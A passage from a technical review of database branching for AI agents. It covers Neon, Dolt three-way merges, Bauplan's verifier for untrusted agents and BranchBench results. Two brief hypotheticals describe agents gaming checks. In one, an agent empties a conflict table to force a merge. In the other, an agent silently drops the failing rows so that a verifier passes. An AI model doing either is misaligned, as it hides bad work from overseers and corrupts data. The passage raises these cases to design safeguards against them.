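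Production and the branch can assign the same order number to different orders. If the last order they share is number 10,000, the next customer's order in production and the agent's next test order in the branch will both be number 10,001. If someone later copies the agent's new rows into production, their numbers will collide with those of real orders. The shop should instead rerun the INSERT in production, where each row gets a new number.

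### Do agents create 20 times more branches than people?

Liu and colleagues state in a single sentence that they "observed" agents at Neon creating 20 times more branches and performing 50 times more rollbacks than humans, and the reference they give leads only to Neon's website. DoltHub's *Agents Need Branches* objects that the origin of these figures is unclear, but calls them "directionally correct". DoltHub makes Dolt, a competing database with branches, so it benefits from the claim that agents need branches but not from the publicity for Neon.

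The objection is fair. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Databricks, so they may have had access to internal data, but readers can't check that data. The sentence doesn't specify what period the ratios cover or whether they compare totals or averages per user. "Rollback" could mean the SQL command or restoring an earlier branch state.

Databricks' later *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents created 97% of Neon's branches and 80% of its databases in October 2025, compared with 0.1% of each two years earlier. That is about 32 branches created by agents for every one created by a human. If Liu and colleagues were comparing totals, their ratio of 20 would correspond to a share of 95%, which agrees quite well with Databricks' figure for branches.

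Part of the difference comes from agents creating more databases. An 80% share means agents create four databases for every one a human creates, which matches the figure for Lakebase in *How agentic software development will change databases*, by Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin. Dividing 32 by 4 gives about eight times as many branches per database, assuming that agents mostly branch databases created by agents. This ratio is still large, and it is a better guide to how agents work differently from people.

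It is also unclear what counts as an agent's branch. When a Replit user chose to preview an old checkpoint of an app that an agent had built, ordinary Replit software had Neon create a branch. Databricks doesn't explain whether it would count that branch as an agent's.

Other figures measure different things. Thoughtworks writes that Neon reports about half a million branches a day, over 80% of them created by agents, but that percentage looks like the one Neon usually gives for databases. Neon reports more than 40,000 new databases a day on its *About us* page and over 20 million databases started daily on its home page. A database that shuts down when idle can start many times a day, so the larger number is a poor guide to how many exist. None of these sources updates the claim about rollbacks.

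Pandis and colleagues report that people and agents using Lakebase create about ten branches in the average project, and that some projects have chains of branches more than 500 deep, each created from the one before. They present this as a kind of evolution, in which an agent creates variants of an application, tests them and continues from the best. All three work for Databricks, which sells Lakebase. A chain of 500 branches could equally come from a script that creates a new branch at every step and never returns to an earlier one.

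DoltHub also objects to Neon's use of the word "branch". Programmers expect to be able to compare and merge branches, and Neon provides neither operation, so DoltHub would call Neon's copies forks. The missing operations hardly matter for a single migration, since the agent has a script to run again. They matter more if twenty agents have each corrected different customer records by trial and error, because somebody then has to work out which rows each agent changed.

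## Dolt and Bauplan: branches that can be compared and merged

When an agent's work on a branch turns out well, the team still has to get it into production. They can replay the agent's statements on the production database, promote the branch to replace that database, or merge the branch into it.

A replay works well for a migration with a tested script, but if an agent has spent an hour correcting delivery addresses by trial and error, a replay repeats its wrong guesses too, on rows that may have changed. Promotion keeps exactly the state that the agent tested, but it discards every order that customers have placed since the branch was created. Replit used promotion to restore old checkpoints. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that with several agents there may be no single branch to promote, because each agent succeeds on a different part of the data.

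A merge keeps both the agent's corrections and the customers' new orders. The software first has to find what changed on each side, which is slow on a large database if it reads both versions in full.

### How Dolt finds out what changed

Dolt is an open-source database that can replace MySQL, with a version for PostgreSQL. It copies the commands of Git, the program that most programmers use to track versions of their code. It stores each table in a structure called a *prolly tree*, and DoltHub's *Prolly Trees* describes how to build one:

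1. Dolt sorts the rows by primary key, the value that identifies each row. In the orders table this is the order number.
2. It cuts the sorted list into chunks of about 4 kB. A calculation on the keys and the size of the current chunk determines where each cut falls.
3. It computes a hash of each chunk's content and uses the hash as the chunk's address. This is *content-addressed storage*. Identical chunks have the same address, so Dolt stores them only once.
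4. It makes a second list with the highest key and the address of every chunk, then cuts and hashes this list in the same way. It repeats this until a single chunk remains, the root.

The shop's 10,000 orders of 200 bytes fill about 500 chunks. If each entry in the second list takes 30 bytes, that list fills four more, and the root sits above them. When an agent refunds one test order, the chunk with that order gets a new address, so the chunk above it and the root change too. Dolt writes three new chunks, about 12 kB, and the two versions share all the others. A branch is a pointer to a version, so according to DoltHub, creating, deleting or rolling back a branch only changes a pointer.

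To compare the two versions, Dolt starts at the roots and follows only the entries whose addresses differ. Equal addresses mean equal content, so it can skip everything below them. Here it reads six chunks, three from each version, while comparing two ordinary database trees would mean reading about 1,000. The saving shrinks when changes are scattered. A 4 kB chunk holds about 20 of these orders, so by the formula from the previous section, correcting a random 1% of the orders changes about 18% of the chunks.

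The same rows always produce the same tree, whatever order they were written in. In a migration like the one on Neon, an agent could quickly confirm that the clean run of the script produced the same table as the patched branch by comparing their root hashes, provided the script doesn't write anything that varies between runs, such as the current time.

The design slows reads, an effect that Ang and colleagues measured and the next section covers. Gou and colleagues write that Dolt compares whole tables, so each branch operation takes longer on a larger table. DoltHub's documentation contradicts this, as do Ang and colleagues, who have no product to sell and describe Dolt's branch operations as near-instant. Gou and colleagues built a competing system, and the lead they measured over Dolt, up to 18.5 times on four workloads, may be real even if their explanation is wrong. DoltHub isn't a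 reliable guide to its competitors either. In its *Cursor Says Agents Need Database Branches*, the writer knows of no branching system that uses the write-ahead log, although Neon does.

Gou and colleagues' own tests illustrate why shared storage matters for comparisons. They changed 1,000 random rows in a copy of a 100 GB table. Their system found the differences in 0.19 seconds by reading only the new data, whereas a SQL query over both tables took 316 seconds.

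### Base, ours and theirs

Merging two versions requires knowing more than where they differ. If production has an order as "shipped" and the branch has it as "paid", either could be the newer value. DoltHub's *Three-way Merge in a SQL Database* (2024) gives an example in which merging two short lists by comparing only the lists leaves the user with three decisions.

A *three-way merge* also looks at the state from which both versions started. Dolt's names for the three versions are *base* for that common starting point, *ours* for the branch that receives the changes, here production, and *theirs* for the branch that supplies them, here the agent's. For each cell, meaning one column of one row, the rule is:

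- If only one side has changed the cell since the base, the merge takes that change.
- If both sides have changed it to the same value, the merge takes that value.
- If they have changed it to different values, the merge reports a conflict.

Suppose an agent handles customer complaints on a branch. It corrects the house number on order 512 from 14 to 41 and marks order 730 as refunded. Meanwhile, in production, the warehouse ships order 512 and the customer cancels order 730.

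| Cell | Base | Ours (production) | Theirs (agent) | Merged |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Order 512, status | paid | shipped | paid | shipped |
| Order 512, house number | 14 | 14 | 41 | 41 |
| Order 730, status | paid | cancelled | refunded | Conflict |

Dolt puts the conflict in a table named `dolt_conflicts_orders`, with separate columns for the base, our and their values. Someone chooses a value for order 730 and deletes the row from the conflict table to mark it as resolved. The merge can't finish until that table is empty (DoltHub, 2026). Since 2025, users have also been able to preview conflicts without changing the database (DoltHub, 2025).

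This lets agents read and resolve conflicts with ordinary SQL, which is convenient but a little risky. According to DoltHub's merge instructions, deleting a conflict row without doing anything else keeps production's value. An agent trying only to complete the merge can therefore empty the conflict table with one DELETE and discard its own corrections without looking at them. Taking "theirs" everywhere would instead overwrite the customer's cancellation.

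Conflicts in the table's structure need more care. DoltHub's *What Should Happen when there is a Schema Conflict?* (2024) explains that Dolt merges structures before rows. If two branches each add a column named `refunded_at` with different types, the result is a schema conflict, according to DoltHub's *Conflicts*. The automatic ways of resolving it take the entire table from one side, including its rows. If the shop chooses the agent's version of the orders table, the merged table lacks every order placed since the branch began. Those orders remain in Dolt's history, but the website no longer finds them.

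Order 512 merged without a conflict because the two sides changed different columns. DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020) presents this as the desired result, and it usually is. But this parcel left for number 14 before anyone merged the correction. The merged row shows it as shipped to number 41, so an employee who looks up the order won't know why the customer never received it.

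Gou and colleagues' system compares whole rows, so it would have reported a conflict for order 512. They consider this a limitation and call cell-level resolution the natural next step. They are right when the columns are unrelated, but comparing whole rows is safer for a status and an address, even though someone has to review more conflicts.

### Ten units promised from a stock of five

Merges can go wrong even when the two branches never change the same row. Suppose the shop has five coffee machines left and two agents handle requests from business customers, each on its own branch. Each agent sees five machines and inserts an order for all five. Each branch is correct by itself. The two orders have different order numbers, so both branches merge into production without a conflict, and the shop has now promised ten machines.

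On a single database, the second agent would have seen the first agent's order, or waited for its lock. The isolation that makes branches safe for experiments also hides each agent's reservation from the other. Changes to separate rows can then together break a rule that neither change breaks alone, a problem Gou and colleagues mention among their open questions.

Keeping a running count of available machines doesn't reliably solve this, even though both agents would change the same cell. If each agent reserves all five machines, both change the count from 5 to 0. The merge treats this as the same change made twice, keeps the 0 and reports no conflict. If the second agent had reserved only three machines, its count would be 2, and the merge would report a conflict. To catch the problem in both cases, a merge tool would have to treat the column as a count and subtract both reservations, and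 the database would need a rule against negative stock. When both agents reserve five, the result would be −5, which the rule would reject.

Code merges have the same problem. *On the Correctness of Software Merge* (2026) examined 43,774 file merges from 76 Java projects and found that existing tools, including Git's, sometimes produced incorrect results. Its standard of correctness covers only the merged file's syntax, so a merge that meets it can still produce a broken program.

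The remedy is to check the merged state, because checks on the separate branches have already passed. Database constraints can do part of this checking. Suppose one agent deletes an inactive customer on a branch while that customer places an order in production. No row has changed on both sides, but the merged database contains an order for a customer who no longer exists. If the orders table has a foreign key that requires every order to refer to an existing customer, Dolt detects the violation and refuses to commit until somebody fixes it.

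A merge has to check every constraint against the rows from both branches. An agent might add a constraint that no order total can be negative, while production gains a credit note with a total of −20. The agent's branch satisfies the constraint, and the row that violates it isn't among the agent's changes. DoltHub (2023) explains that the first versions of Dolt's merge checked only the incoming changes, so they would miss this violation. Dolt now builds the merged database first and then checks the constraints.

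An ordinary check constraint looks at one row at a time, so it can't add up the orders for coffee machines. The shop needs a test query for that. It also needs somewhere to run it, because in Dolt's documented procedure a merge without conflicts or violations commits straight away. The shop can use another branch:

```sql
CALL DOLT_CHECKOUT('-b', 'merge_check');
CALL DOLT_MERGE('agent_a');
CALL DOLT_MERGE('agent_b');

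SELECT s.product_id, s.on_hand, sum(o.quantity) AS promised
FROM stock s
JOIN orders o ON o.product_id = s.product_id
WHERE o.status = 'reserved'
GROUP BY s.product_id, s.on_hand
HAVING sum(o.quantity) > s.on_hand;
```

The first line creates a branch of production. The query then lists every product for which customers have reserved more units than the shop has. It returns one row, with five coffee machines in stock and ten reserved. The shop can merge the first agent's branch into production and have the second agent start again from the new state.

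Customers keep ordering while the tests run, so production may have changed again by the time the tests pass. The tool servers have the same gap between a preview and its approval. If production has changed, the shop has to bring the new orders into the check branch and repeat the tests, or briefly stop accepting orders. A constraint avoids this problem because the database checks it as part of the merge. The shop should therefore express every rule it can as a constraint and use test queries for the rest.

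### Bauplan: write, check and publish

Bauplan builds this sequence into the command that runs a job. Bauplan is a *lakehouse*, a system for analysis that keeps large tables as files in cheap cloud storage and lets programs in several languages process them. Most of the work consists of *pipelines*, in which each step computes a new table from earlier ones. The shop might run a nightly pipeline that cleans up the day's orders, computes each customer's spending from them, and produces a report for the managers.

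Lakehouses usually store their tables in a format such as Apache Iceberg, which makes a write to one table atomic, so that readers see all of it or none. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, argue that this isn't enough. If an agent breaks the second step of the shop's pipeline, the first has already replaced the orders table. Anyone who then combines the orders and spending tables gets an incorrect mix of tonight's orders and yesterday's spending, even though each table is valid on its own.

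Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, describe how Bauplan avoids this. When someone starts a pipeline on a branch, usually the production branch `main`:

1. Bauplan creates a temporary branch from it.
2. The pipeline writes its tables to the temporary branch.
3. Bauplan runs data tests and any checks that the user has supplied there.
4. If nothing fails, it merges the temporary branch back and deletes it.

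Readers of `main` see all the new tables at once. If a step or a test fails, they still see yesterday's complete set, and the temporary branch stays open for debugging. The merge moves no data, because it only updates the record of which files belong to which table. Pipeline developers can also declare the columns and types that each step must produce, so that Bauplan can reject a table with, say, a missing customer number before saving it.

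As described, the checks run before the merge. If another job updates `main` in the meantime, nobody has tested the combination. One run could compute spending per region while another replaces the list of regions. Both would pass their checks, and the published report would still use the old regions.

Bauplan also merges whole tables instead of rows. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports only about ten conflicts per 100,000 attempted merges. The rate is low because code generates the tables, and conflicts arise only when two people or agents change that code at the same time. The shop couldn't expect such a low rate for an orders table that customers and agents edit directly. The figure counts only detected conflicts, so it doesn't measure how many clean merges were wrong.

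### Untrusted agents and the verifier

Bauplan's founders want to let agents work on production data without trusting them. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) borrows from *proof-carrying code*, a 1990s idea in which the supplier of a program also supplies evidence that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the evidence. In the paper's version, the owner of the data writes a *verifier*, a function that examines a branch and returns true or false. The agent may do anything on its branch, but software outside the agent runs the verifier and allows a merge only if it returns true.

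Tagliabue and Greco tried this on a pipeline they had broken on purpose with incompatible versions of two Python packages, NumPy and pandas. The agent could read logs, query tables, create branches and start runs through Bauplan's tool server. In a sample run, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 looked up the failure, changed the package settings and tested the repair on a branch. Results varied greatly between models. Some models failed, including GPT-5-mini, but Tagliabue and Greco report that none of the failures disrupted the lakehouse.

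This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the work is described as a feasibility demonstration and no success rates are given. A package mismatch also makes the pipeline crash, so even a simple verifier can tell whether the repair worked. An agent that gets the pipeline running again by quietly dropping the rows that caused the crash would be much harder to detect. The verifier would need a rule about row counts or total revenue, which somebody would have to think of beforehand.

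Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco therefore have an engineer confirm the merge after the verifier has passed it. That works for a handful of repairs, but Sheng and colleagues report hundreds of thousands of new branches per week on Bauplan and expect review to become the bottleneck. Spending five minutes on each of 100,000 branches a week would take about 8,300 hours, the full-time work of about 200 people. Most of these branches are probably temporary, and no person needs to see them. The company's totals are hard to reconcile, since *GitLake* reports hundreds of thousands of branches both for a single week and overall, while the February paper gives a total in the millions.

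### What the formal model found

Tagliabue and Greco argue that agents cannot damage production data. Their first reason is that an incomplete pipeline never reaches the people and programs that use the tables. Four months later, Sheng and colleagues found a way for an incomplete pipeline to reach them.

They had described Bauplan's design in Alloy, a language for small formal models with a tool that searches for states that break a rule. Their model contains tables, versions of tables, commits that record which version of each table is current, and branches that point to commits. The only operation that changes data creates a new version of one table and moves the branch forward. A pipeline is a sequence of these operations. The model assumes that Iceberg's guarantee for single tables holds, and it has no rows, so it can't reveal a problem like the ten coffee machines.

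The model first reproduced the expected difference between pipelines with and without a temporary branch. The search then turned up this sequence:

1. The nightly pipeline writes tonight's orders to its temporary branch and crashes before it computes the spending.
2. Bauplan leaves the branch open for inspection, as designed.
3. Another agent starts a new branch from it and does some work of its own.
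4. That agent merges its branch into `main`, and tonight's orders come along.

Production now combines tonight's orders with yesterday's spending, which the temporary branch was supposed to prevent. Every step was allowed, and the merge had no conflict. Sheng and colleagues don't report this happening to a customer.

PostgreSQL avoids the problem by hiding the work of a failed transaction from everyone. Bauplan could hide failed branches too, but then nobody could reuse the finished part of a run. If the first step took two hours and only the second was faulty, it would help if an agent could fix the second and continue from there. *GitLake*, published in July 2026, recommends thinking of nested branches in this way and leaves the counterexample to future work. A narrower rule might be enough, in which agents can branch from a failed run but Bauplan refuses to merge the result into `main`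 until every table in the interrupted pipeline is up to date. Until Bauplan has such a rule, a person or a separate program should control merges into `main` and check where a branch came from as well as what is on it.

### Branches inside an existing engine

Several newer projects have more or less added version control to existing storage engines, which DoltHub maintains nobody can do. Gou and colleagues built theirs into MatrixOne, a database that never overwrites stored data, and they state that the storage layer needed no changes. Their system requires compatible table structures, so it can't yet merge an agent's branch that has a new column. Gnomon is an extension for ordinary PostgreSQL. Its *Git for Postgres data, built for agents* claims that a branch opens instantly, stores only its own changes, and supports reversible three-way merges. It also claims that PostgreSQL enforces limits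 on an agent's merges. With a limit of twenty rows, for example, the forty refunds would go to a person. Gnomon's branches share a server with the website, as PostgreSQL 18's clones do. Zhang (2026), in *Zeta-Lite*, describes a small database that runs in a web browser and could serve as an agent's memory. It already keeps timestamped row versions for its transactions, so a branch only needs to record when it split off. A merge publishes the branch's changes to the main database, but this first preview can't save branches, so the user has to merge or drop them before storing the database. All of these are the developers' own claims, and Zeta-Lite's engine is closed source, so outsiders can run Zhang's speed tests but can't inspect how it merges.

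## BranchBench: how branching systems cope with agent workloads

Most speed claims so far come from companies that sell the databases. Ang and colleagues at Columbia University released BranchBench in April 2026. It tests six ways of branching a database on the same five workloads, and none of the six completed all five.

BranchBench imitates agents with scripted workers instead of a language model. The workers run SQL from templates, which makes the runs repeatable but leaves out the time a real agent spends thinking.

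### Branch, mutate, evaluate, prune

Each worker repeats a loop of four phases, and one pass through the loop is a *step*:

1. **Branch.** The worker picks an existing branch that may still have more children, creates a new branch from it and connects to the new branch.
2. **Mutate.** It runs a set number of schema changes and data changes there.
3. **Evaluate.** It runs queries that test or score the result.
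4. **Prune.** It deletes the branch with a set probability.

All the workers share one tree of branches. The settings limit how many children each branch can have and how deep the tree can grow, so the same loop can produce a single layer of branches off the root or a deep tree with many branches at each level. Some workloads also run queries that compare the surviving branches. The database belongs to a fictional wholesaler with warehouses, customers, orders and stock.

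| Workload | Workers × steps | Children of the root / of other branches | Depth | Schema changes, data changes, queries per step | Chance of deletion | Comparisons |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Software development | 5 × 20 | 5 / 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 10% | 1 |
| Failure reproduction | 1 × 10 | 10 / none | 1 | 5, 45, 1 | 100% | None |
| Data cleaning | 10 × 20 | 10 / 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2 |
| Tree search | 10 × 100 | 10 / 10 | 25 | 0, 1, 1 | 10% | None |
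| Simulation | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 / none | 1 | 0, 50, 1 | 100% | 1 |

In software development, agents build features in parallel, like the loyalty tiers from the first section. In data cleaning, they try different repairs, such as setting missing account balances to zero on one branch and deleting the customers with missing balances on another.

Monte Carlo tree search is the most demanding pattern. Suppose an agent has to decide which warehouse ships each pending order. Each level of the tree stands for one order, and each branch at that level assigns it to a different warehouse. The agent scores a partial plan by quickly filling in the remaining orders and adding up the cost, then works further on the cheap plans. It has to keep many half-finished plans because any of them might turn out best. In a simulation, the agent doesn't have to keep half-finished plans, since it just plays out 30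 days of random orders in each of 1,000 branches and counts how often the stock runs out.

The published table of settings is slightly inconsistent, so the real runs must have differed from it a little. The limits for data cleaning allow at most 10 + 30 + 90 = 130 branches, but the workload creates a branch in each of its 200 steps and never deletes one. The simulation deletes every branch at the end of its step and then compares all of them, so the software presumably saves each result before deleting the branch.

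Ang and colleagues ran PostgreSQL 18 and Doltgres, the PostgreSQL version of Dolt, on a rented server with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. They used Neon, Xata and TigerData as hosted services. Each workload had two hours, on a database with five warehouses:

| System | Software development | Failure reproduction | Data cleaning | Tree search | Simulation |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Neon | 25 of 100 steps | Completed | 26 of 200 | 33 of 1,000 | 348 of 1,000 |
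| Doltgres | Completed | Completed | Completed | 170 of 1,000 | Failed, steps unknown |
| TigerData | Partial | Completed | 16 of 200 | Partial | Failed |
| Xata | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| PostgreSQL file clones | Failed | Completed | Failed | Failed | Completed |
| PostgreSQL savepoints | Failed | Completed | Failed | Failed | Completed |

The Xata row is weak evidence about Xata's design because the company disabled the researchers' access during the experiments. The researchers believe Xata should in principle manage failure reproduction. The TigerData tests ran into undocumented limits on how often a customer may call the service. Both systems also took far longer than the others to create a branch, even one at a time, which is hard to reconcile with the three seconds Xata advertises.

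### Ten branches to find one bad transaction

Savepoints completed only failure reproduction and simulation. A search for a faulty transaction shows why both are easy for savepoints. Suppose a check finds an order whose recorded number of items doesn't match its list of items, and one of the last 1,000 transactions caused the mismatch. The agent starts from the database as it was before those transactions and replays the first 500. The mismatch appears, so the faulty transaction is among those 500. The agent discards this state, starts again and replays the first 250. This time the data is fine, so the faulty transaction is between 251 and 500.

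Each test halves the number of transactions that could be responsible. Since log₂(1,000) is just under 10, the agent needs about ten branches. If transaction 372 is responsible, the ten replays could end at 500, 250, 375, 312, 343, 359, 367, 371, 373 and 372.

A savepoint is enough for this because the agent keeps only a yes or a no from each attempt. It sets a savepoint in the old state, replays, tests and rolls back to it. The replay has to leave out the original COMMIT commands. Somebody also has to restore the old state first, because a savepoint can't restore a state from before its own transaction began. A Neon branch can start from that state directly.

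The simulation works the same way, with 1,000 workers that each have their own connection and transaction. Each trial produces a few totals, and the worker can then discard everything else.

Tree search fails with savepoints because the agent has to return to plans that a rollback has discarded. Say plan A ships the first order from the northern warehouse and plan B ships it from the southern one. To try B, the agent rolls back to the savepoint before A, which discards A. If B turns out to be more expensive, the agent has to run all of A's statements again to return to it. Keeping each plan in its own open transaction wouldn't help much either, because B would have to wait for A's lock as soon as both changed the same stock row.

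Within these limits, savepoints did very well. Starting a transaction was the fastest of the six methods and the only one that didn't slow down as more workers used it at once. But nobody else was using the database during the test. On a live server, the simulation's open transactions would lock stock rows that customers need, and BranchBench doesn't measure the effect of those locks.

Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, reran BranchBench at MIT to evaluate their own branching system. Savepoints again failed three of the five workloads, but PostgreSQL clones did much better than at Columbia, completing all five. Ang and colleagues blame the clones' failures at Columbia on PostgreSQL's ban on connections during cloning. Zhou and colleagues used Btrfs file-system snapshots, so their setup may have avoided the problem or closed the connections in time. Either way, the failures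 at Columbia don't show that file clones are unsuitable for these workloads.

### Neon's limit of 20 running branches

Neon gives every branch its own compute, and its hosted service allowed only 20 to run at once. When the limit blocked another, the benchmark marked the step as failed and went on to the next. This explains why Neon completed 25, 26 and 33 steps in three quite different workloads.

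Neon's *Select the right compute size with predefined compute configurations* already gave 20 as the default limit in 2024. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind the benchmark, notes that Neon documents it as a soft limit. However, Ang and colleagues write in a shorter version of the paper from May 2026 that they reached it even on the most expensive subscription.

This limit applies to running computes, and Neon allows many more branches. Neon's *Pricing Plans* lists 25 branches per project as included in the larger paid plan, with a maximum of 5,000 and a charge of $1.50 a month for each extra one. Since idle computes shut down, an agent could keep hundreds of idle branches and activate a few at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that Neon completed only failure reproduction, which they attribute to a maximum of 25 branches. That is the number included in the plan, so paying for extra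 branches might have got them further, at least until they reached the limit on running computes.

For the simulation, Ang and colleagues count Neon's 348 trials as a complete failure because the final comparison needs all 1,000. This is strict, because a manager could still use an estimate from 348 trials, provided the refusals were unrelated to the trials' outcomes. If stock runs out in about 10% of trials, the standard error of that estimated share is about 1.6 percentage points with 348 trials and about 0.9 with 1,000.

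Speed is the more lasting difference. Creating a branch took up to 25 times longer on Neon than on Doltgres, and switching to one took up to 1,500 times longer. Neon has to handle a request over the network and start a compute instance, whereas Doltgres only changes a pointer.

Some of this gap comes from the test setup, since Neon ran remotely and Doltgres ran on the researchers' own server. The researchers tried to run Neon's open-source version themselves but could not get it to work reliably. In the May version, they state that the comparison isn't like-for-like, though they expect the main pattern to hold without the network delay. That seems right for creating branches, because starting a server takes time wherever it runs. The 1,500 figure is a poorer guide to how Neon would perform on a local machine.

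Once a worker was connected, Neon's separate computes were an advantage. When every branch ran queries at the same time in a test, Neon's total throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of branches. Doltgres's throughput stopped growing at four branches because all its branches share one server.

### Why Dolt's reads were up to 4,000 times slower

To compare the two on complete runs, Ang and colleagues used a smaller version of each workload, with one warehouse and fewer workers and steps. Neon spent most of its time managing branches, and Doltgres spent most of its time running queries. Most individual operations took similar amounts of time, but reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower on Doltgres. (One passage in the paper gives 2 to 4,000.)

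BranchBench's explanation is that Dolt has to search a tree of data chunks for every read, which takes longer as branches and changes accumulate. But one of its tests casts doubt on the part about branches, because a single worker's reads from one branch didn't slow down as more branches were added. Doltgres was even faster than Neon at fetching single rows, because it didn't have to cross the network.

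In its first response, DoltHub (2026) acknowledged that Dolt's storage has some inherent overhead but wrote that there was "no good excuse" for a factor of 4,000. Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) traced two of the slow queries to the part of the software that decides how to run a query.

The first query reads about 100 neighbouring orders from a table of 150,000. The table's primary key has three columns (warehouse, district and order number), and the query compares all three at once. Doltgres didn't recognise that it could use the key for this, so it read all 150,000 rows and checked each one. A full scan is slow with one branch or with a thousand. The second query, from the simulation, joins the stock table to the order lines. Doltgres looked up the stock separately for each order line, while PostgreSQL built a lookup table once and used it for all of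 them. DoltHub corrected both and made some smaller improvements, with these median times:

| Query | PostgreSQL | Doltgres before | Doltgres after |
| - | - | - | - |
| About 100 neighbouring orders | 1.50 ms | 1,032 ms | 1.58 ms |
| Stock shortages and total cost | 215 ms | 44,473 ms | 3,983 ms |

The first query is now 653 times faster and within about 5% of PostgreSQL. The second is still about 18 times slower than on PostgreSQL, which divides the work among several processors. Dolt can't yet do that for joins or table scans. DoltHub was testing its own product, but the before-and-after query plans it published support its explanation well.

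The tree search probably suffered from a similar fault. Ten workers completed 170 steps in two hours, so each step took a worker about seven minutes on average, although it consisted of one new branch, one update and one query joining two tables. Searching a somewhat deeper tree could hardly take that long. The April figures reflect an immature query planner as well as a storage design, so they don't show that lightweight branches inevitably make reads very slow.

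Later results are better but still mixed. Zhou and colleagues reported in September 2026 that their system ran the tree search 6 times faster than Doltgres, which suggests that Doltgres can now finish it. Gou and colleagues, whose database competes with Dolt, ran the simulation on about 47 million rows. Their database finished in 400 seconds, while the MySQL version of Dolt didn't finish in two hours. They ran the other workloads with five agents and 20 steps. This gave their tree search a tenth of the original steps, so the times in their paper can't be compared with Columbia's.

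DoltHub also objects that BranchBench leaves out what Dolt does best. The benchmark never merges a branch or checks what changed on it. To compare branches, it queries each over a separate connection and combines the results itself. Ang and colleagues list every system, including Dolt, as unable to aggregate data across branches, but DoltHub says a single Dolt query can do this. Somebody choosing a database for twenty agents that correct customer records would need to test merging separately.

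### Storage used by each workload

Ang and colleagues also measured how much extra storage Neon and Doltgres used by the end of each workload or when time ran out. The last two columns below divide their totals by the number of completed steps:

| Workload | Neon | Doltgres | Neon per step | Doltgres per step |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Software development | 4.0 GB | 93.1 MB | 160 MB | 0.9 MB |
| Failure reproduction | 0 B | 63.6 MB | 0 B | 6.4 MB |
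| Data cleaning | 4.7 MB | 94.1 MB | 0.2 MB | 0.5 MB |
| Tree search | 4.1 MB | 3.8 MB | 0.1 MB | 0.02 MB |

BranchBench has no figures for the simulation, and it warns that Neon's numbers are only good as order-of-magnitude estimates. Neon's storage metrics started 15 minutes into a run and then updated once an hour, so they could miss branches that a worker had already deleted. The zero for failure reproduction, where the worker deletes every branch, may mean only that no branches were left when Neon measured storage.

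The storage totals also cover different amounts of work. In software development, Neon used 43 times as much storage as Doltgres but completed only a quarter as many steps, so it used about 170 times as much per step. In data cleaning, Doltgres appears to use 20 times as much as Neon, but it completed nearly eight times as many steps, so it used less than three times as much per step.

The 4.0 GB comes from adding a column and filling it in. The UPDATE has no WHERE clause, so it writes a new version of every customer's row. At the standard table sizes, five warehouses have 150,000 customer rows of roughly 600 bytes each, or 90 MB before overhead. So 160 MB per step is about what one would expect from PostgreSQL.

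Doltgres's low storage use is more surprising. One likely reason is that the workers run the same template repeatedly, so many branches may end up with identical customer tables, which Dolt stores only once. The savings would be smaller if each agent tried different thresholds for the loyalty tiers.

The effect is reversed in data cleaning, where each step adds a column that defaults to "false". PostgreSQL records the default once for the whole table, whereas Dolt writes it into every row. Dolt also keeps the history of deleted branches, which explains its storage use in failure reproduction.

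Storing any of these amounts is inexpensive. At Neon's listed price of $0.35 per gigabyte per month, keeping the 4 GB for a month would cost $1.40. Storage becomes a concern when the same migration runs on a database a thousand times larger.

### How many branches does an agent need?

Ang and colleagues conclude that no existing system supports agent workloads at scale. That is fair for workloads with thousands of branches, but few agents need that many. DAPLab itself says that many of today's agent workflows resemble a person creating one branch to test a migration, and that production workloads don't yet fully stress these databases. Lakebase projects also average only about ten branches each.

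The failure reproduction workload, in which one worker uses ten branches one after another, is the closest to an agent testing one migration at a time. Five of the six systems completed it. The sixth, Xata, had an access problem unrelated to the workload. A team with such an agent can choose any of them on other grounds, such as whether it works with the existing database and who can see the data.

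The argument for supporting more branches is that search seems to help agents. Ang and colleagues cite an experiment in which tree search raised an agent's success rate from 3.4% to 30.6% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Those tasks weren't database work, so the result is only indirect evidence that agents will use a thousand copies of an orders table. But if branches come to require few enough resources, agents may well start using them this way.

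BranchBench's lack of a language model also makes branching speed look more important than it would be in practice. Zhou and colleagues recorded a coding agent doing eleven tasks that involved files, a relational database and a search index, then replayed its actions on two branching systems. Their own system, Chronos, replayed them 5.6 times faster than a combination that used Doltgres for the relational data. When the model's response time was included, Chronos was only 1.4 times faster, because the model accounted for 53% of the total time on the slower system and 91% on the faster one. If a model takes a minute to respond before each attempt, opening the branch in ten milliseconds instead of two seconds makes little difference.

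Switching branches can also take more than a database command. Ang and colleagues give the example of a Python program that reads the structure of the tables and keeps using the old structure after the agent moves to another branch. Switching safely means restoring the program's memory and files too. In their preliminary test of a tool for this, saving 1 GB of such state took 1.46 seconds, a delay that would remain even if the database branched instantly.

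Chronos completed all five BranchBench workloads, which no system in the original test did. It runs on an ordinary PostgreSQL database, labels each row version with the range of branches where it is visible, and adds a filter to every query. However, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't yet enforce integrity constraints inside the database. A branch might let an agent delete an order that still has payments, even though production would reject the change. BranchBench wouldn't detect this because it measures branch speed, not whether a write that succeeds on a branch would also succeed in production.

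## PGAIBench: whether a rehearsal on a clone predicts production

A change can succeed on a clone and still break production. In November 2026, PostgresAI, which makes the DBLab cloning program, published a test of how often language models cause such damage and whether rehearsing their changes on a clone prevents it.

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models worked on running clusters of two PostgreSQL 18.7 servers. The *primary* accepts writes, and the *standby* replays the primary's write-ahead log to keep its own copy up to date and can also answer read queries. Other sessions used the databases at the same time. These were test clusters, so no customer lost anything, but queries really were blocked and standbys really did stall.

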